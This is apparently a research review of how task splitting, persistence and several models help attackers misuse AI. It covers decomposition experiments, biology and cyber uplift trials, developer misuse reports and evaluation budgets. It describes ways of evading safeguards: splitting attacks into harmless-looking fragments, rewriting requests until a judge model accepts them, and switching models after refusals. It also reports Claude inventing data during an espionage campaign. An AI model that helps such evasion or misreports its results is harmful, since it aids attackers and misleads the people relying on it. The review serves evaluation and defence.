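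The security-flaw experiment involved more integration, but the guarded model had already produced a complete program, so the last step was only to edit it. Integration still lowered success rates, from 24% to 17% when Mistral 7B did both parts itself and from 25% to 16% when Mixtral did. Neither model refused much, so the most likely explanation is that they lost or damaged something between the two parts. Pairing with a capable model more than made up for this loss with Mistral 7B, but only barely with Mixtral.

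A model that judges a written plan can easily overlook such damage. The laundry robot's undersized battery, for example, looks sensible unless the judge redoes the calculation. A judge may also prefer the more detailed text, even if its details contradict one another. This matters most for the study by Liao and colleagues, whose judges looked for concrete detail and good integration but never saw anyone try to follow the instructions.

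DecompBench is better evidence, because its programs mostly checked what had happened in the system. If an agent used the wrong file from its second subtask in its sixth, it would usually fail a checkpoint. If all six subtasks in an average task had to succeed and were equally likely to, a 68% success rate would mean that each succeeded about 94% of the time. At that rate, tasks with three subtasks would succeed about 83% of the time, and tasks with nine about 56%. But Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between success and the number of subtasks. Perhaps the subtasks in longer chains were easier, or most of the difficulty lay in a few steps.

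The result also applies mainly to work done entirely on a computer, because a project with physical parts has no shared record that later steps can read directly. In this experiment, the files from one step were where GPT-4o's plan expected them, and a later step could read them without anyone copying, measuring or building anything.

The combining models in these studies were mostly small and had one chance to produce a result, so better models would probably achieve more. Researchers could measure the combining step separately by giving the model a full set of correct partial answers and checking how often the finished result works, then repeating the test with one answer that conflicts with the others. This would show whether an attacker's main difficulty is getting the partial answers or combining them.

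## Human trials lasting hours to weeks

In the experiments described so far, software decided what to ask, when to retry and how to combine the answers. In two trials published in February 2026, people with little experience of biology made these decisions, and they had far more time than an ordinary test allows. Participants in one trial spent up to 13 hours on a task at a computer, and those in the other spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Both trials compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet.

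### Up to 13 hours with several models

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, led the shorter trial. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They usually did one long task, with or without models.

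Participants with model access could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. The eight task sets had time limits of 90 minutes to 13 hours per task. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

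Accuracy was about 17% with models and 5% without. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). People with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, they scored 28% and the internet group scored 5%.

On three of the four task sets with expert results, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. On the virology test, the experts scored 22%, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so the extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

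The half-hourly answers show what people gained by continuing. On most task sets, scores rose over time for people with models but barely changed for people without them, so the gap between the two success curves widened. The gap also opened early, and on the three sets where participants had to pick every true statement from a list, people with models gave answers closer to the correct ones at every checkpoint. The widening gap is the trial's best evidence that time and models reinforce each other. It isn't conclusive, because people could stop when they were stuck, and those still working at a late checkpoint may have differed from those who had left.

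The advantage did not grow on the longest task, the 13-hour virology exercise. Scores in the model group fell slightly as the exercise went on, and the final averages were 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent the first two hours learning from the key scientific paper and then worked through six parts in order. People with models did better on the fourth part, worse on the second, third and fifth, and the same on the first. Besides the effect of the paper, a mistake in the instructions complicates the comparison. The instructions left out a required item in the final part, so Zhang and colleagues scored people on seven of the ten criteria there. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise. The task that gave people the most time to persist therefore showed no benefit from models, but it differed from the others in too many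 ways to attribute that result to its length.

### People who scored below the model alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions to models without human help. On the written sets, this was an ordinary automated test. The table shows the four question sets for which they compare the two kinds of scores in detail.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
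| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

On the molecular biology questions, novices who had several models and up to 90 minutes scored about half as well as a model answering by itself. Raising the automated score to allow for persistence would have made it a less accurate forecast of what these novices achieved.

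The novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence for this exception is weak. Only one participant answered each of the 18 questions, so the novices' score of 28% would be five correct answers. The 95% interval around five out of 18 runs from roughly 12% to 51%, which includes the best model's 21%. A few participants had also found some of the questions online.

A simple calculation shows how a person can make a model's answers worse. Suppose the model is right with probability m. The person keeps a right answer with probability "keep" and turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability "repair". Then

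final success = m × keep + (1 − m) × repair

Suppose the model recommends a suitable battery for the laundry robot half the time. If the builder keeps 80% of the good recommendations and repairs 10% of the bad ones, the builder ends up with a suitable battery 45% of the time, five percentage points below the model alone. Extra hours help only if the builder uses them to keep more of the good recommendations or repair more of the bad ones. If the model were right just 10% of the time, the same builder would reach 17% and outperform the model, because there would be few good recommendations to spoil and many bad ones to repair. The trial partly fits this pattern, since people gained most over the models on the set where the models did worst.

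About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed doubt over which of several models to believe. But when they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A language model labelled these behaviours from the participants' notes, so the figures are approximate, but they agree with the test scores. Several models give a novice more answers to choose from, but choosing well requires knowledge the novice lacks.

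Refusals probably don't explain the low scores, because about 90% of participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. That figure comes from the same notes, and a participant who received a vague answer may not have realised that a safeguard caused it.

These results count against the assumption that a persistent human always raises a model's score, but they don't show that the model's score is an upper limit. Anyone who realises that the model is usually the better judge can copy its answer and get roughly the same score, provided they pick a good model. The models also had only one attempt at the written questions, so the comparison doesn't show what persistence with a reliable verifier would have added. The scores are also averages, and a low average can hide a few people who used the models very well. A developer worried about the most successful attackers would want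 to know how the best participants compared with the models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written questions don't test the practical work that a biological project requires. To test it, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

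Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented a longer piece of laboratory work with both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers chose low-hazard materials and kept the tasks separate. They stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

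The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block hazardous requests. All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment.

| Result | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
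| Days until half the group had completed cell culture | 45 | 31 |
| Median attempts needed for cell culture | 4 | 3 |
| Median attempts needed to measure small volumes accurately | 8 | 5 |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If three more of the 77 people with models had completed all three tasks, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 9.1%.

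Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results therefore rule out an enormous effect on the main outcome, but they can't distinguish a useful effect from none.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the evidence on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that access raises the chance of success. This estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis, because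 the researchers chose the method after seeing results. The interval includes a modest reduction in success, and its upper end makes a tripling on a typical task unlikely.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing. Among all participants, the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, which was a significant difference. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, but this average treats people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole trial, which makes the difference look smaller. Half the model group had succeeded after 31 days, and it took two weeks longer for half the internet group to succeed.

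Participants with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models got that far. With another month, more of the model group might have finished the tasks, or more might have got stuck at the same difficult step. In one core task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate as the other group because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

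Participants' total use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier use didn't predict success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success, but the evidence is weak. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. At most, the finding is a reason not to apply the automated budget results directly to people.

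### Trials in cyber security

Breaking into a computer takes no laboratory skill, and attackers can usually check reliably whether an attempt worked, so persistence should be more effective there. AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial measuring what AI adds for attackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

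Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that the gain from AI was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with its help. A trial of this size could have missed a fair-sized effect. A trial with two groups of 78 has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to about 51%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

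The follow-up, published in June 2026, compared people with AI agents on offensive cyber work. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI available in April 2026 puts such work within reach of many more people than the models of 2025 did, including people without special expertise. The follow-up used newer models than the trial, and those models did the work themselves instead of advising a person. Comparing the two studies therefore can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing the novice. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, removing the novice often raised the score even with models of the same generation.

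A larger data set comes from a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cyber security training. It covers 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that some of the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops that nobody corrected. The competition was not a randomised trial, so teams that chose to use agents may have differed in skill or motivation from teams that didn't. Still, getting stuck in these loops resembles the novices' difficulty in judging answers about biology.

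### Both groups could persist

In each biology trial, people in both groups could keep trying, so the comparison measures how much a model helps people who are already persisting, not how much persistence adds to a model's results. To see the difference, suppose researchers could measure people's success at building laundry robots under four conditions.

| | One attempt | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
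| Internet only | 2% | 30% |
| With a model | 10% | 60% |

Persistence raises success with a model from 10% to 60%, so a one-attempt test would miss most of what a patient builder can do. If the figure for one attempt with a model were 55% instead, persistence would add only five points, and the one-attempt test would be nearly right. An eight-week trial with two groups would produce 30% and 60% in both cases, because it measures only the right-hand column.

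The trials contain indirect evidence about the left-hand column. In the laboratory, about four in five participants in each group eventually learned to measure small volumes accurately. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was five with models and eight without, a difference that was not statistically significant. If participants had been allowed only one attempt, at least half of the people who succeeded in each group would have failed, so persistence mattered a great deal on this basic task.

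The half-hourly answers in the shorter trial measure the benefit of continuing more directly, because they come from the same people over time. But a participant with six hours has little reason to produce a good answer after 30 minutes. The early answers may therefore be worse than those of someone who knew they had only 30 minutes, which would exaggerate the benefit.

### A trial that would isolate persistence

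A better design would vary time, the number of models and training separately, and assign each at random. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations:

- time: one session with one submission, or eight weeks with unlimited submissions;
- models: the single best model, or that model and several others;
- training: none, or perhaps 20 hours of practice in splitting tasks and checking answers.

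The single-model groups need the best model, because otherwise a gain from having several might only mean that one of the others was better. The untrained groups should spend the same 20 hours on something unrelated, so that the trained groups don't also get more contact with the researchers and their equipment. Participants have to know their deadline from the start. Two more groups with only the internet, one for each length of time, would show whether extra time helps more with a model than without one. Researchers should also run the models alone, with one attempt and with many, to find out how much of the gain from retrying depends on having a person involved.

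Researchers estimate the effect of time in such a trial by comparing everyone who had eight weeks with everyone who had one session, whatever models and training they had. They use the same participants to estimate the effects of models and training, so the trial doesn't need eight times as many people as a simple comparison.

The trial would still be large if its task were as hard as the one Hong and colleagues chose. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% reliability takes about 430 people on each side of the comparison, or 860 across the eight main groups. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 on each side. Using a task of medium difficulty, or recording how many steps each person completed, would therefore provide far more information for the same money. Testing whether two factors reinforce each other, such as whether training matters only for people with eight weeks, takes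 roughly four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from one factor.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) takes its human results from a study of 48 people working with models to analyse software. The study divided each person's score by the time they took. This rate separated self-described experts from novices, but it would be a poor measure of persistence, because it would rank a builder who gets half the robot working in one hour above one who finishes it in three. Researchers studying persistence should report success at each point in time, and report cost separately.

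### How far the results apply to a real attacker

Both biology trials used models from around the middle of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on day 28 of the laboratory trial, and participants used it from then on, but much stronger models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do. The formula for keeping and repairing answers suggests how novices' results might change with a stronger model. If the model's own success rate rises from 50% to 90% and the builder's habits stay the same, the builder's success rate rises from 45% to 73%. A trial that used the older model would then understate what novices can now achieve, but the gap between the builder and the model alone would widen from 5 percentage points to 17.

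An expert might gain more from the same model. Hong and colleagues use this to explain why their trial differed from reports of models speeding up the work of trained scientists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and know what to ask next. If half of a model's recommendations are good, a builder who keeps 95% of those and repairs half of the bad ones would end up with about 72% good. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data-science work, cites earlier research in which experts were better at splitting tasks and evaluating output, while some novices kept rewording their requests without getting closer to a solution. But it describes the overall evidence as mixed, since some studies found no benefit from experience and one found that AI made experts worse.

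Neither biology trial tested experts with models, so the trials can't settle this. In the laboratory trial, prior experience didn't clearly change how much models helped, but the researchers had excluded anyone with much experience. A larger gain for experts also wouldn't necessarily mean a larger threat. An expert may already be able to do the harmful work unaided, in which case the model saves time, whereas helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt it.

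Training could plausibly improve the novices' results, and four hours is very little. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants had. Yet some participants in the shorter trial already had experience testing models or writing prompts for them, and the group as a whole still often scored below the models. If the main difficulty is recognising wrong answers about biology, a course on prompting will help less than a course on biology, but the biology course takes longer and makes participants less like novices.

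Participants' motivation and working conditions differed from an attacker's, so these trials could understate or overstate what an attacker would achieve. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour, and most people answering the written questions got no reward for being right. A committed attacker might check answers more carefully. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the laboratory results, because those participants earned a bonus for completing the trial and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. They were not allowed to study the subject outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, but an attacker could do both. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain those resources and combine the tasks, probably while trying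 to avoid attention.

The most common explanation for the weak laboratory result is that the work required physical skill, but the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. The participants' own views do support it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment. However, models helped most clearly with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants had more trouble with models on a task that required them to analyse information and choose the right materials, which text can help with. The cyber trial also found no significant gain, although its participants needed no manual skill.

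## Reported misuse cases

Participants in the human trials worked on practice tasks and had no reason to hide what they were doing. Reports of actual misuse describe people with harmful goals, real targets and sometimes months to work. Most of these reports come from AI developers, which look for misuse on their own services, ban the accounts involved and publish a selection of cases. The cases confirm that some attackers keep going after failures, divide their work into parts and use several models, but they are much weaker evidence of how much those practices help.

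### An espionage campaign with few people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The investigation took ten days. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign lasted, but some of the work continued across sessions over several days.

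The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This software split each operation into parts that looked legitimate on their own, passed them to separate copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. The intrusion tools were mostly standard ones that anyone can download, and the group's own programming went mainly into connecting them to the model.

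Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. These figures measure effort, which can be a poor guide to importance. For example, a model may do nearly all the work on the laundry robot, but the robot would not run for two hours if its builder had not spent five minutes rejecting a battery that was too small.

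Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An intruder can test a password by trying to log in, but has no equally quick way to tell whether a stolen document is valuable.

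### Job applications and the Las Vegas explosion

Other reported cases involved far less engineering. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) describes people using the company's models to prepare material for possibly fraudulent applications for remote jobs in software and other fields. In February, OpenAI had described a similar scheme under the same title and said it resembled operations that Microsoft and Google had tentatively linked to North Korea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a North Korean employment scheme on Anthropic's own service.

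This kind of fraud suits repeated attempts because a rejection by one employer doesn't prevent an application to another, and an applicant who sends hundreds needs only a few to succeed. A model that reduces the work each application takes can therefore help even if it makes none of them more convincing. The three reports show that such schemes continued for months and appeared on two developers' services. They don't establish that the same people moved between services or combined models, and OpenAI could not determine the locations of the people in either of its cases.

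Police said that the man who blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. By OpenAI's account, the answers may have saved him some searching, but he could have found the same information without a model, so the case doesn't show that the model made the attack possible.

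### Attackers who used more than one model

Two cyber cases from early 2026 involved models from more than one developer. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control traffic into a network, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers. One model wrote most of the tools and plans, and another gave advice when the attacker needed help getting deeper into a particular network.

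AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, and the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. The models' plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt when a network differed from the plan. A second model could supply another plan, but the attacker still had to work out which parts applied. The novices in the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty choosing between answers from several models.

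The second case is an attack on Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit Security found that a hacker had used Claude for about a month and stolen 150 gigabytes of data. Claude resisted at first but later carried out thousands of commands, though it still refused occasionally. When Claude ran into problems, the hacker asked ChatGPT for further advice. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) instead reports that the attack lasted until mid-February and that a small group carried it out, breaching nine agencies.

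Parts of this account are in dispute. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicity, since it released its findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. Anthropic confirmed that it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and a company representative said the hacker had kept trying until Claude's safeguards failed. The evidence that the hacker persisted is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that the second model contributed much.

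Attackers may also combine models because each is good at a different job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote messages as more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 users. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. The workers made the live video calls, which Claude could not do. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled, so refusals don't explain why the operators used other models.

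In another case from the same report, a service for life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them. Some of the researchers worked on making a virus spread more easily or evade immunity, which could help develop either vaccines or weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. The arrangement resembles the one Jones and colleagues tested, but Anthropic doesn't report how good the other model's answers were, so the case doesn't show how much the combination achieved.

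### Persistence on one target and across many

Attackers often persist by trying other targets. When the attacker in the AWS case met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one. GTG-1002 pursued about 30 organisations, and a French-speaking activist in Anthropic's 2026 report got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations. A failed attempt may alert one organisation but doesn't necessarily affect the next, so an attacker who cannot restart at one target may still get many attempts elsewhere.

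How much an attacker gains by trying many targets depends on what the attacker wants. If the chance of success is 10% at each of 30 targets and the results are independent, there is a 96% chance of at least one success. That is enough for a criminal who will accept any victim, but a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry still has only a 10% chance of getting them. A low success rate in an evaluation may therefore be reassuring about the spy, but it is little reassurance about the criminal.

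Some attackers also set up environments they can restart. One Chinese-speaking group in the 2026 report tested its programs on laboratory copies of security products and had Claude revise the programs until they worked. A failure on a copy does the attacker little harm and doesn't warn the eventual target. Wei and colleagues expected this kind of preparation from attackers without restarts. The copies don't reproduce everything about a real network, but evaluators still can't rule out retries just because the final target is a stateful environment.

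Retrying is harder when a project needs physical tests. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The group could easily rerun its simulations, but each further field test would need another rocket.

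Long use doesn't necessarily mean large gains either. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. Anthropic doesn't claim the researcher intended harm.

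The report's closest thing to a measurement of task splitting comes from an Iranian operation that used Claude to build malicious software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. This points in the same direction as the controlled experiments on splitting, but the report gives no success rate for the divided work, so the size of the effect can't be compared.

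### Turning campaigns into a test

A reported case is more useful to evaluators if they can repeat it under controlled conditions. Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *FragBench* with 24 reported cyber campaigns, including GTG-1002. They wrote requests based on the public reports, and Claude Opus divided each campaign into four to 16 fragments. Changing details such as file names gave 100 versions of each campaign and about 25,400 fragments in total.

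FragBench has an attack test and a defence test. In the attack test, one model rewrites the fragments until a judge model accepts each one as harmless. A third model then carries out the accepted fragments in an isolated environment with simulated targets, and a fourth checks whether the combined result achieved the original goal. Within ten rounds of rewriting, the share of fragments that passed the judge rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. The judge explained its objections after each round, which is more feedback than a real attacker can expect.

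In the defence test, Mehta and colleagues examined whether software can recognise an attack from the combined records of many sessions. They trained seven detectors on actions from the attacks and from harmless projects. The detectors had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96 overall. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack actions detected, and a perfect score is 1. The judge was near chance on the same fragments, but only because the researchers had rewritten them until it accepted them.

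The detectors' scores probably overstate their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the records of the harmless projects, which nobody ran, while the attack records came from real runs. A detector could therefore have learned to tell invented records from real ones. Mehta and colleagues matched several features of the two sets, such as the length of the outputs, but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

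Detection results also depend on the balance between harmless and harmful records. The best detector had 94.7% accuracy on both GTG-1002 and a much smaller campaign called Operation Dream Job, but its F1 was 0.81 on the first and only 0.06 on the second. This can happen even when a detector misses nothing. For example, a detector might catch every harmful record but also flag 5% of harmless ones, which is 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless records. If there are also 200 harmful records, 80% of its alarms are correct, but if there are only five, 9% are. If attacks are a tiny share of use on a real service, a detector with the same error rate would mostly flag innocent people.

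Turning a campaign into a script also removes much of what made it difficult. The FragBench researchers decided in advance how to divide each attack, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would probably adjust the division along the way. When a run failed, they found the cause and repaired the request by hand, so every attack in the published set works. GTG-1002, by contrast, succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets. The script also leaves out the choice of targets, the approvals and most of the decisions about what to do after a failure. FragBench can therefore test whether safeguards detect a divided attack, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a real organisation.

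The 24 campaigns are also uncertain evidence of how attackers use models. Investigators directly observed attackers using a language model in 13 of them. In another five, they either inferred this or found it only in malicious software that nobody had seen in use. Model use is unconfirmed in the remaining six, so for those the test shows how someone could have used a model, not necessarily how anyone did.

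### What developers can see

An AI developer sees only the activity on its own service. Anthropic notes that its account of GTG-1002 covers only Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company as just one part of the AI world. If an attacker switches to a second model, the first developer may see a project stop halfway and be unable to tell whether the attacker gave up or continued elsewhere. The two early 2026 cases came to light instead because AWS and Gambit found files that the attackers had left publicly accessible, so these cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

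Suppose 100 builders each ask ten questions about a laundry robot. Half ask one provider all ten, and the other half ask two providers five questions each. A provider that recognises a robot project only after eight related questions will find some of the first group and none of the second. Its report would suggest that builders never combine models, although half of them do.

The same threshold makes persistence look more common than it is, because someone who asks two questions and gives up never reaches it. In the GTG-1002 case, sustained activity eventually triggered detection. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it also looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Published cases may therefore overrepresent attackers who persist on one service compared with those who spread their work over several.

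Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This count doesn't show how common such misuse is, because it excludes everyone Anthropic failed to detect and one attacker may have many accounts. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two Iranian units. The company also says that the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so the share of them that involve task splitting or several models doesn't show how common these practices are.

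Attackers who run models on their own computers are even harder to detect. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that such reports would be informative only briefly, because attackers would switch to local models within a year. The 2026 report shows that many were still using a commercial service, but it also describes a surveillance system in Mali that ran on local models. Banning the developer's Claude account prevented further help with the design, but the finished system kept running.

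### What attackers could have done without a model

None of these cases has a comparison group. Investigators saw only what happened with the models, so their conclusions about uplift are informed judgements. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and concludes that several campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. AWS likewise believes that the attacker in its case would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

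According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and the main change was in how much labour they required. If a model cuts the work for each target from ten hours to one, a person with 100 hours can try 100 targets instead of ten. At a 5% success rate per target, the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to five, but a test of success on a single target would not show this gain because the chance at each target is the same.

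Developers could provide better evidence from records they already hold. For GTG-1002, Anthropic gives the approximate number of targets but not how many attempts the group made at each, how many of Claude's claims turned out to be false, or how often a person rescued a failing operation. Those counts would cover only detected attackers on one service, but evaluators could use them to decide how many attempts, how much time and how much human help to allow in a test.

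## How evaluation reports handle attempts and budgets

Evaluators have to choose how many attempts and how large a budget to allow, and so far they have had no counts from real attacks to guide them. Their choices differ widely, so the same score in two reports can mean different things.

### Attempt counts in 2024 and 2025

Wei and colleagues compared how many attempts earlier cyber evaluations used. The UK and US AI safety institutes allowed ten attempts per task in their joint 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. In 2025, OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3 and Anthropic reported pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of two academic sets of cyber tasks, Cybench used three attempts and NYU CTF used five.

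Scores based on different numbers of attempts are not directly comparable. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 40% on pass@10, 46% on pass@12 and 79% on pass@30.

The reliability of a score also depends on the number of runs behind it. OpenAI calculated its pass@12 from only 16 runs, so a single success on a task would put the estimate for that task at 75%, with a very wide margin of error.

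Wei and colleagues compared earlier evaluations and found none in which testers rewrote the model's instructions after a failed attempt, trained it further or redesigned the software around it. Only the o1 report, which allowed up to 100 steps, and one academic study varied how many steps the model could take.

### Fewer attempts, larger budgets

By 2026, AISI was making fewer attempts at each task and allowing far more tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that April, covers two groups of capture-the-flag tasks. On the easier tasks, AISI gave older models ten runs and newer models five, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. On the harder tasks, it gave every model five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Five of these longer runs allow up to 250 million tokens per task, compared with 25 million for ten of the shorter runs.

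The published scores are averages over the runs, so they are pass@1 figures, measured with a large budget. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed the whole attack three times. AISI reports this count as well as the average of 22 steps completed, so readers can work out what retries would add. The estimator gives a 71% chance of at least one complete attack in three attempts.

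A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in six out of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That raises the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts to 97%, although the difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

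The table compares three sets of tests from 2026. The bottom row is the study by Kassianik and colleagues that measured budgets in dollars.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Human steering | Help from other models | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, easier capture-the-flag tasks | 5 (10 for older models) | 2.5 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
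| AISI, harder capture-the-flag tasks | 5 | 50 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million tokens | Goal and network access given, then autonomous | Not stated | Not stated |
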